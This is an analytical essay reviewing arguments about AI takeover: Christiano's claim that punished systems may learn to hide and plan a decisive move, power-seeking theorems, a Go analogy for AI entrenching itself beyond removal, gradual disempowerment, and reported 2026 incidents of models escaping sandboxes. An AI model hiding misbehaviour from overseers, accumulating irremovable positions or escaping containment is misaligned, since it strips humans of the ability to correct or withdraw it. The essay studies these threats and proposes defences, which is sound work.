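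A simple example shows how this could encourage hiding. Suppose 100 systems have unwanted aims, and 80 of them seek power openly while 20 hide. Developers catch 90 per cent of the open ones and 5 per cent of the hidden ones. That leaves eight open systems and 19 hidden ones, so the hidden share rises from 20 to 70 per cent. If retraining changed the aims of the systems they caught, the world is still much safer than before. But if a quarter of the 72 open systems they caught learned only to hide, there are 37 hidden systems, nearly twice as many as at the start.

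Christiano also thinks that when developers punish a system for crude misbehaviour, such as disabling the server it runs on, it may learn either to behave or to avoid whatever people are likely to detect. He says it is unclear which it would learn. In the bad case, the system concludes that half-measures don't work and that it has "got to think really, truly big". A system that had been gaining power position by position would then plan patiently for a single decisive move, as in the decisive-move view.

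The objection is much weaker against access that a company grants because a system is useful, since such access brings no extra risk of discovery, as in the earlier calculation. Some manipulation might also survive if training against obvious persuasion taught systems to persuade people less noticeably. The positional view is most plausible for gains that look like good service.

### The power-seeking theorems

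All of this assumes that AI systems would want power in the first place. The usual reason for thinking so is that power is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that it is useful for a wide range of final goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned a version of this idea into a theorem. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each one, with later rewards discounted at a rate γ. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state *s* as

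Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. The average runs over many possible reward functions, so a state has high power if it is a good starting point for many different goals. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit when the agent values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

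In their main example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, which is a single state it can never leave. In the right-hand room, it can settle in whichever of two states is better. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, one draw averages 1/2 and the better of two draws averages 2/3, so shutdown has a power of 1/2 and a state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3. The left-hand room falls in between because the agent can stay in only one of its two states.

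The theorem generalises this. If the options from one state include a copy of the options from another, the first state has at least as much power under most reward functions, and under some further conditions it also tends to be optimal to go there. "Most" here means that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states, at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the other. If an agent could settle in any of 100 states, one of them shutdown, then shutdown would be the best in only about one shuffle in 100.

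Training does not reliably produce optimal policies, however, and Turner and colleagues left learned policies to future work, which Turner took up in a 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent which learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews these results but notes that Turner has also argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. It leaves open whether today's leading models represent shutdown as a cost.

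In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that shuffling rewards reveals much about any particular agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes would make him prefer robbery, but this doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Training likewise makes some values far more likely than others. Carlsmith cites a similar point by the researcher Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car to break down.

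Thorstad also proposes replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than either room, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. People would then have an easy way to neutralise a dangerous agent. If a clever agent would instead see Dreamland as equivalent to shutdown, then counting options is a poor guide to its behaviour.

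His broadest objection is that wanting some power is very different from wanting enough to disempower humanity. Most people want money, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. This objection is stronger against the decisive-move view than against the positional view, which assumes only that AI systems would have an ordinary desire for money and access. But its supporters then have to show that ordinary gains would add up to something people could not reverse.

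Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) poses a harder problem for the positional view. Tarsney considers agents with any goals and finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants, and the claim predicts behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An AI system choosing between a larger budget and access to a police database is far from having that chance, so the theory predicts least about the stage that matters most to the positional view.

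### A Go model of AI power

Go can help describe how small gains might add up. The mapping below was constructed for analysis and does not come from the literature on AI risk.

| Go | AI power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | A deployment, permission or account | Access to a ministry's payment system |
| Liberty | A practical way to withdraw the system | Staff who can still do the work themselves |
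| Influence | Sway over decisions that people still contest | Draft decisions that officials often change |
| Sente | A move that people have to answer | A security warning that leads to wider access |
| Living group | A system too costly to remove | Software that a bank needs for several unrelated tasks |
| Territory | Decisions that people no longer contest | Benefit awards that nobody is in a position to overrule |

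The liberties in the table belong to people. Suppose a benefits office started with six ways to withdraw its AI system: experienced staff, the old software, a rival supplier, money to pay for a change, a right to cancel the contract, and a minister willing to take the blame if payments are late. In the diagram, the office is the pair of white stones (O) and the system's deployments are the black ones (X). The staff have since retired, the old software no longer runs, the rival supplier has closed and the money has gone elsewhere, so the office has two liberties left, the right to cancel and the willing minister.

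```
. . . . . .
. . X X . .
. X O O . .
. . X . . .
. . . . . .
```

White can still respond by playing immediately to the right of the pair, which would make a group of three stones with four liberties. If Black plays there first, the pair, which represents the office, will have only one liberty left. The office could make a similar move by hiring people who know the work, since they could take over some of it and help find a new supplier.

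An AI system also has liberties, such as the servers, customers and funds that keep it running, and people can remove the system by cutting these off. A group with two eyes, which cannot be captured in Go, would correspond to a system that people have two independent reasons to keep. If a bank uses the same system to process payments and to run fraud checks required by law, it would still need the system for payments even if a regulator waived the checks. This protection is weaker than in Go, because people can always remove the system if they are willing to accept the consequences.

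If this model is right, counting deployments is a poor way to measure AI power. A chatbot with a hundred million users has many stones, but none of them is alive if its developer can switch it off in an hour and the users can go elsewhere. The adviser that no employee dares to contradict has only one stone but a lot of territory. Stones also help each other only if they are the same colour, so systems from different developers, or successive versions from the same one, count as a single player only if they would act together, as they do in Christiano's second, rebellious equilibrium.

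### Signs of a strengthening position

Someone defending against gradual gains would watch how organisations use AI systems as well as what the systems can do. An important measure is how long an organisation would take to resume its work after switching a system off. Managers are likely to guess wrong, so it would be better to test this by switching the system off for a few days each year. They could also count how often staff overrule the system. A falling rate may only mean that the system's advice has improved, but if staff stop catching errors that managers have planted, they have stopped checking.

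An AI system that seeks influence would tend to recommend giving itself more access, or retiring the people and software that could replace it. An honest system might recommend the same things because they save money, so an organisation would need a second opinion from someone with no stake in the answer. If another AI system gives that opinion, it should have a different developer and different training, because closely related systems may share a fault.

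*What failure looks like* raises the question of whether a country's hospitals, banks and armed forces could recover if many AI systems failed in the same week. Governments would have to test this in quiet times, since Christiano expects the failure to come during a war or another emergency. Developers should be slow to train away every small misbehaviour they find. If they keep some examples out of training, they can later use them to check whether a system has stopped misbehaving or has only learned which kinds of misbehaviour people notice.

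## The view that power is lost although no AI seeks it

AI systems that never seek power could still end up with most of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this. A version appeared later that year as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people, and that AI could end that need. Nobody would have to plan the result, and each AI system could be doing what its owner asked.

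### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also do it without trying, because no economy or government has ever run without their labour, taxes, attention and consent. Even a dictatorship eventually collapses if it can't feed its population. This second kind of control is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

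If AI systems did the work better and more cheaply than people, both kinds of control would weaken. For example, a strike achieves little against an employer who doesn't need the strikers. AI would also make institutions that already gain by harming people, such as companies that sell addictive products, more effective at it.

Competition makes it hard to avoid delegating decisions to AI. A company that has a person check every decision will be slower than its rivals and may lose customers to them. A country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind one that doesn't. Each manager or minister who delegates a little more may be making a sensible choice, and those who refuse tend to lose their positions to others who will delegate.

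### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, so most of the economy consists of people producing things for other people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do harder ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate. AI may be able to work that out too. The change could look familiar at first, since *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems acting alone.

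Governments tax and regulate human labour far more heavily than AI, which gives employers another reason to switch. People also stop training for professions they expect machines to take over, so employers need the machines sooner. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages in the early years would therefore not show that the danger had passed.

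"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can become absolute. Suppose people's total income triples from 100 to 300 while the whole economy grows from 100 to 30,000. They can buy three times as much of anything whose price has not changed, but their share of total income has fallen from 100 to 1 per cent. If the price of land rises as fast as the economy grows, they can afford only a hundredth of the land they could before.

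Culture similarly depends on people to pass on ideas and customs, so those that ruin their followers tend to die out with them. That limit would disappear if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar personality in other companies' models.

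People might not experience the cultural change as a loss. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture could flourish in the same way while having little effect on society's direction.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments, like coup plotters, could use AI systems to replace people who might refuse orders. They would then lose the officials who use their judgement when a rule would produce a cruel result. AI systems could also draft laws too complicated for citizens to follow without an AI system's help, even though elected politicians still signed them.

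### A state that lives on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies with a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a source such as oil. Rulers who don't depend on taxing their citizens have less reason to listen to them, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive changes. A government raises 100 a year, at first mostly from a 30 per cent tax on wages and later mostly from a tax on AI companies' profits. It is considering a school programme that costs 5 a year and would raise wages by 10 per cent.

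| | Before AI does most of the work | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 200 | 50 |
| Tax on wages | 60 | 15 |
| Tax on profits | 40 | 85 |
| Extra tax from the school programme | 6 | 1.5 |
| Tax lost if everyone strikes for a month | 8.3 | 1.25 |

Before the change, the programme earns the government 1 more than it costs, so even a selfish ruler would pay for it. Afterwards the government loses 3.5 on it. The programme pays for itself only if total wages are above about 167. The strike also loses most of its effect, because the machines now keep running, whereas before the change it stopped the factories as well as the wages.

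A government that cared about its citizens, or feared losing an election, would still build the schools. But the citizens would depend on votes and goodwill alone, and other changes would weaken both. The AI companies pay 85 per cent of the state's income, so ministers will listen when they ask for fewer restrictions. The companies can also spend their profits on persuading the public. Citizens who live on state payments have more to lose by opposing the state, and a government with automated police no longer has to worry that officers will refuse its orders.

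Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the three systems cannot be relied on to correct one another. If people lose their wages and the state supports them, the economic problem becomes a political one, because they then depend on the state continuing to behave well. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the state would make it more vulnerable to harmful cultural changes. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes how specialists each assume that a system they know less well will solve the problem.

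The record of oil states gives this argument only partial support. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the state gets its money. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials. A state that had automated all three roles would depend less on its citizens than any oil state has.

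### Bad measures and accumulating damage

Christiano reached a similar conclusion through a different argument in the first half of *What failure looks like*. Trial and error works well when the result is easy to measure. An AI system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. It can't use trial and error to learn how to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement would show whether it had succeeded.

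Institutions would therefore pursue measures that stand in for what people care about, and increasingly powerful AI would widen the gap between the two. A police force that wants fewer complaints might reduce crime at first and later suppress the complaints. Investors who want to improve the world might end up with advisers who only make them feel that they have improved it. People could correct the measures for a while, but eventually the corrections would become too complicated for them to work out, and they would have to leave that job to AI systems trained on yet another measure. Christiano expects people to get richer during much of this, and thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

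The scenario that illustrates Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends more violently. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, disinformation has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed much of people's trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. A society without this earlier damage might have recovered, but markets crash, riots break out, and governments can't coordinate a response because each is struggling with crises and failing infrastructure at home. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

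One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but economies recovered from it, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. The scenario ends with nobody in control, so it could be an existential catastrophe without being a takeover.

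| Account | What drives the change | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | A working society that people can't steer |
| Christiano on measurement | AI pursues measurable substitutes for what people want | A society that looks successful and that people can't steer |
| Kasirzadeh | Many kinds of damage weaken society | A shock causes a collapse |
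| The positional view | AI systems seek secure positions | AI systems keep what they have gained |

The loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without bad measures, because an AI system that understood its employer perfectly could still make the employer's workers unnecessary. The loss Christiano describes could happen even with full employment, if society pursued the wrong measures. In both accounts, institutions keep working, while Kasirzadeh expects them to break.

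### The difference between drift and strategy

In Go, a player places each stone to try to win. In the no-planner view, people place the stones themselves, each for a local reason, and there is no opponent. A company might have to respond to a rival's adoption of AI as a Go player responds to a forcing move, but the rival is only trying to sell more. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers to speak of risk pathways rather than "threat modelling", because that term implies that somebody is making the threat.

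If no AI seeks power, developers could test every system for secret loyalties and plans to escape and find none, even as people lose control. The systems can still mislead people without such intentions. In Christiano's example, the police system hides complaints because hiding them improved its score, and it need not have any further aim. It would therefore help to check whether the system's reports are true, but not to look for a plot.

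Obstacles should also affect drift and strategy differently. Suppose a government taxes AI until human clerks are cheaper. If companies had adopted AI only to save money, they would start hiring clerks again. An AI system that wanted to keep its position would try to prevent this, perhaps by cutting its price below cost or by making its records hard for anyone else to use. People defending against a strategic AI therefore have to expect a new move after each countermeasure, while those defending against drift mainly have to change the financial incentives. Companies will still look for ways around a costly rule, even if their AI systems do not.

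People can also lose power to AI systems that seek it and to systems that don't at the same time. Christiano sees no clear boundary between a system whose measure no longer tracks what people want and one that has stopped pursuing the measure. An influence-seeking system would also gain power more easily in a society that had already handed most of its decisions to AI.

### Could people take the power back?

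Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of influence as "effectively irreversible". According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people lose their influence and never have a realistic means of restoring it. Most of the argument so far supports only the first condition. If no AI system seeks power, none has a reason of its own to refuse when people ask for their influence back, so something else has to stop people from regaining it.

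In a 2021 AXRP interview, Christiano suggested that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose the reversal. By then, most of these actors would be AI systems. If they oppose the reversal because they have aims of their own, this explanation is the same as the positional view.

Competition between countries is a better explanation for the no-planner view. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, and one of them puts people back in charge of its companies and ministries. If its economy then grows by 2 per cent a year and its rival's by 5 per cent, the rival's will be twice as large after 24 years. Neither country can safely go back alone. If they went back together, neither would fall behind, so the change is irreversible only if they can't reach and keep an agreement. Lost skills would make even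 a joint reversal slow and expensive, but people can relearn them.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, thinks the countries and companies leading in AI could reach an agreement. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that there are only a few of them, that they deal with each other repeatedly, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders of what was coming. He adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the parties would still have to bargain over how to divide the gains from cooperation, and that no division is obviously correct. Leaders might also accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and left everything to their AI systems afterwards.

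Davidson's main objection is that the people who own and direct the AI systems would keep their power. Most citizens might lose theirs, but power would then be concentrated in human hands. He guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, everyone losing power anyway is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit answered that the person nominally in charge of a large institution is often closer to being its servant. If a government's AI systems serve the state as a whole, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose, but if the systems serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship.

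Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument he was criticising. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and anyone who wants to keep up has to use AI systems that return a tiny part of what they produce and spend the rest on worthless aims of their own. The systems don't seek power, and people adopt ideologies that make the arrangement seem reasonable. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. It depends on the systems being somewhat misaligned, and he doubts this would last because people could set millions of AI researchers to work on the problem.

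The argument that this loss of power would be irreversible is incomplete. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives good reasons why one company or country would struggle to reverse course alone, but it does not show that everyone acting together would fail. Like Kasirzadeh's paper, it also assumes that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out.

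### Aristocrats and kings

Barnett, who also criticised the comparison with the conquistadors, questions whether losing relative power would be bad. Commenting on a forum post by Kulveit, he pointed out that hardly anyone regrets aristocrats' loss of influence during the Industrial Revolution. The economy was growing, so individual aristocrats did not have to end up worse off, and most other people gained. People might likewise live well on their property, as retirees do, and trade with AI systems that had different goals. Laws already protect each person from the far greater combined strength of everyone else. Barnett adds that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, in which case a flourishing AI civilisation could be a good outcome even if people had little power in it.

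Other readers asked what people would have to sell if machines did everything better, and whether AI systems that invested better would eventually own everything. David Duvenaud, another of Kulveit's co-authors, answered the historical point in a 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to others. As far as he understands, aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

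Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period at first, because almost everything would become cheaper. The danger comes when land or energy runs short again. The rest of society might then regard an acre that supports a few people as a shameful waste, since the same resources could run millions of digital minds. But he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep a small income forever.

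Kulveit suggested that people might own the AI economy only in name, and compared this to the position of the British king. Britain's tax authority descends from officials who collected customs for the Crown in the thirteenth century. It still collects money in the king's name, but the king now has very little say over how much it collects or where the money goes. One reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after a civil war, James II was overthrown, and later British kings gave up power peacefully, knowing what had happened to those two and to Louis XVI of France.

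Barnett's example shows that a group can lose relative power and still live well. But the aristocrats could take jobs, go into business or marry into the new fortunes, and they lived under laws made by other people with similar needs. None of this would be true of people in an economy that had no use for them. His argument is also about whether the outcome would be bad, not whether people would lose power, and they would have lost it even if they lived in comfort under AI systems they could not overrule.

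### From drift to takeover

A co-author conceded in an online reply to a critic that the paper does not say enough about how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover. The co-author added that one reason to study gradual disempowerment is that it probably makes a takeover more likely, much as a race between developers does. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is that people get partway into gradual disempowerment and then either fail to align a more capable system or lose control to a much faster takeover.

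In Christiano's account of a joint revolt, the positions AI systems hold make the revolt more likely to succeed, whether the systems sought those positions or people simply gave them the roles. Companies also replace their models regularly. If a new model had aims of its own, a single software update could give it all the access its harmless predecessors had accumulated over the years.

### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

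Some of their proposals would limit AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of property, and tax AI revenues to support people and pay for human participation in important industries. Kulveit and colleagues regard such measures mostly as stopgaps. Companies will try harder to avoid rules that cost them more, and if only some countries adopt a rule, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least control. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should introduce such a tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

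Davidson suggests a way to avoid permanent dependence on the state. The government would tax AI once to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. This would remove the need for a new political decision every year, but the state would still have to protect the property. People might never recover from a single confiscation, because they would have no wages to fall back on, as people who lose their savings today do.

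Other proposals would strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for each person's interests, and a requirement that people be able to understand the laws and scientific results that AI systems produce. Davidson warns against treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, because an aligned system might govern more wisely than people do, and refusing its help could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues do not want to preserve every human job either, but they say that nobody yet has a convincing picture of how people would keep meaningful influence alongside very capable AI, or a concrete plan for achieving it.

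Better forecasts might help people act in time. Duvenaud and others are training a language model only on text written before about 1930, to test its predictions against later events and then apply the same methods to the coming decades. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, along with the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. They would pay particular attention to cases where one kind of power can be used to gain another, such as the use of AI in lobbying.

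## The view that institutions and conflict will check AI power

In the accounts so far, people mostly sign what an AI system has drafted, hand over a little more control each year and find out too late that they can't take it back. Sceptics expect people to strike, sue, pass laws and fight one another over AI long before it holds most of the power. They also think organisations change too slowly for AI to spread through them unopposed.

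### Feedback in the other direction

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this case against gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He examines two of them, Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms and Kulveit and colleagues' account of institutions that stop needing people. Both describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, as when a ministry relies on AI, loses its experienced staff and then relies on AI more. Feedback can also reduce the danger. If an AI system wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits, angry voters might force the ministry to rehire its clerks.

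A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Let *x* be the share of decisions that AI systems make. Each year people hand over a fraction *a* of the decisions they still make, and take back a fraction *r* of those they have handed over:

yearly change in *x* = *a*(1 − *x*) − *r* × *x*

If people hand over 10 per cent of their remaining power each year and take nothing back, the AI share approaches 100 per cent. If they also take back 5 per cent of the AI share each year, it levels off at 0.10 / 0.15, or two thirds. Resistance can therefore stop the process even if it is only half as strong as the pressure to adopt.

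Jedlička finds several sources of resistance that the scenarios leave out. People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. If the public blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, the anger still has political effects. People also organise, as they did when the Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and when farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Those revolts had little lasting effect, but many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

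He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party can restrict deployment directly, and the United States leaves more to companies. People in one place might therefore see what happened elsewhere before making the same choice.

Jedlička's main proposal is that a "social singularity" could come before the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which advances in AI abruptly transform society. People who expected the technological singularity might react so strongly that they redirected or stopped AI development, making the prediction self-defeating. People might also ignore the warnings. He expects paths to branch and sometimes reverse, but he gives no probabilities and does not rule out a takeover.

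His criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider revolt but expect automated security forces to contain it. The real disagreement is about how strong resistance would be once institutions no longer needed people. Suppose that people's ability to take decisions back shrinks along with the share they still make, so that *r* becomes *r*(1 − *x*):

yearly change in *x* = (1 − *x*)(*a* − *r* × *x*)

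With the same values of 10 and 5 per cent, the AI share now never stops rising. Holding it at one half would require an *r* of 20 per cent, twice the pressure to adopt. The sceptical view therefore holds only if resistance either starts out strong or keeps its strength as AI spreads.

### Why organisations may be slow to hand over power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI as a tool, and that its largest effects will take decades. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

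A new AI method changes little until somebody builds a product with it and organisations change how they work. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely shown up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained much from it only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Development is also slower when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers can't let them crash while they learn.

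Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps to loss of control. More capable AI systems gain more power, and that power then leads to loss of control. Bostrom and others doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first step by limiting what even very capable systems can do. In Go terms, they would deny AI systems territory regardless of the systems' goals.

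In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour monitors that call in a person when something unusual happens, circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, limits on access to what a task requires, and actions that people can undo. They prefer these to having a person approve every decision, because that person would end up approving decisions without really checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful rival. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, and companies to pay for this work because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors. Their main example is self-driving cars. Cruise fell behind the more cautious Waymo partly because it lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

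Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system would have to behave well in minor jobs before anyone gave it important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had told it to hurry would not be trusted with more important work. This argument addresses worries about a careless system well, but a system that waited for an important job before misbehaving would pass the same tests. In Christiano's account, that is how influence-seeking systems gain responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on by inspecting a system's internals and using other AI systems to help.

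The Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves out military AI, where competition may be fiercest. It concedes that regulators could act too late if adoption were very fast, and that they were slow to act on social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product. The harm from a gradual loss of human influence would be similarly hard to trace.

The essay is optimistic partly because Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They give little weight to tests in which people lose almost nothing by being persuaded, such as one that asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. If their prediction is wrong, the essay's argument implies that people would find it harder to stay in control.

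By late 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. They observe that many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics assume superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Other people treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and his colleagues want to reform the institutions, and they call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence.

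The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that AI systems would also check one another. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview. He argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, so a personal AI assistant would block manipulative AI as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues that breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. This defense works only if the assistants stay on their users' side, which they would not do in the joint revolt that Christiano describes.

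Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. The two agree on what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable. They differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Other guests who disagreed about existential risk also differed mainly over forecasts and causes, so evidence about how people respond to AI ought to help resolve these disagreements.

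### The resistance of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox. OpenAI announced the second on 25 September, five days after a research model gained limited internet access. It abandoned the training run involved. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

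The September pause covered only internal work, so ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept running, as the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had had similar incidents, moved about 150 product engineers into safety and reliability work and froze some of its training environments. The pauses show that a leading developer will give up time when something goes visibly wrong, but not what anyone would do about a slow loss of influence in which every system might work as intended.

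OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. But OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) noted in *AI #195*.

Opposition in Congress also grew. In February, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complained that the American left had largely refused to engage with AI. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill gave opponents of superintelligence a concrete proposal to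 support, but it has not become law, so it has not forced any company to stop its work. By November, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), Casar was giving priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of their technology. The suit uses those warnings as evidence, but filing it did not halt development.

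Earlier litigation suggests that the courts could take years. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who found his own work in AI companies' training data in 2022 and began suing them over copyright, counts 142 such cases in the United States. Companies have kept training models in the meantime. Butterick (2026) writes in *Big AI to humanity* that the federal government has filed a statement in one of the cases supporting the view that training on copyrighted works is fair use.

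All of these efforts concerned the development of new models, and none made an employer or ministry stop using a system it already had. They are therefore better evidence that people would resist a dangerous new model than that they would resist a gradual loss of power.

### How resistance could fail

Resistance might come too late. If AI systems made 5 per cent of an agency's decisions and their share doubled every year, it would reach 80 per cent by the time a law that took four years to pass was in place. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that adoption is much slower than this where mistakes have serious consequences, and they consider the speed of adoption important to measure.

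People might also accept payment for giving up their influence. Jedlička expects many workers, suppliers and investors to depend on AI companies for their income and to form an "AI-loyalist" bloc that defends those companies. A government could spend some of the companies' profits on everyone else. Many people might reasonably prefer this money to a long political fight if the payments continued, but they would have less and less power to insist that they continue.

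Conflict could also help someone seize power. Jedlička recognises that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. Rulers could also use violence against AI companies to justify claiming emergency powers. In a footnote, Jedlička adds that a superintelligent AI might be able to foresee and even set off social upheavals. It could then provoke a crisis to gain from the response, as a Go player does with a forcing move.

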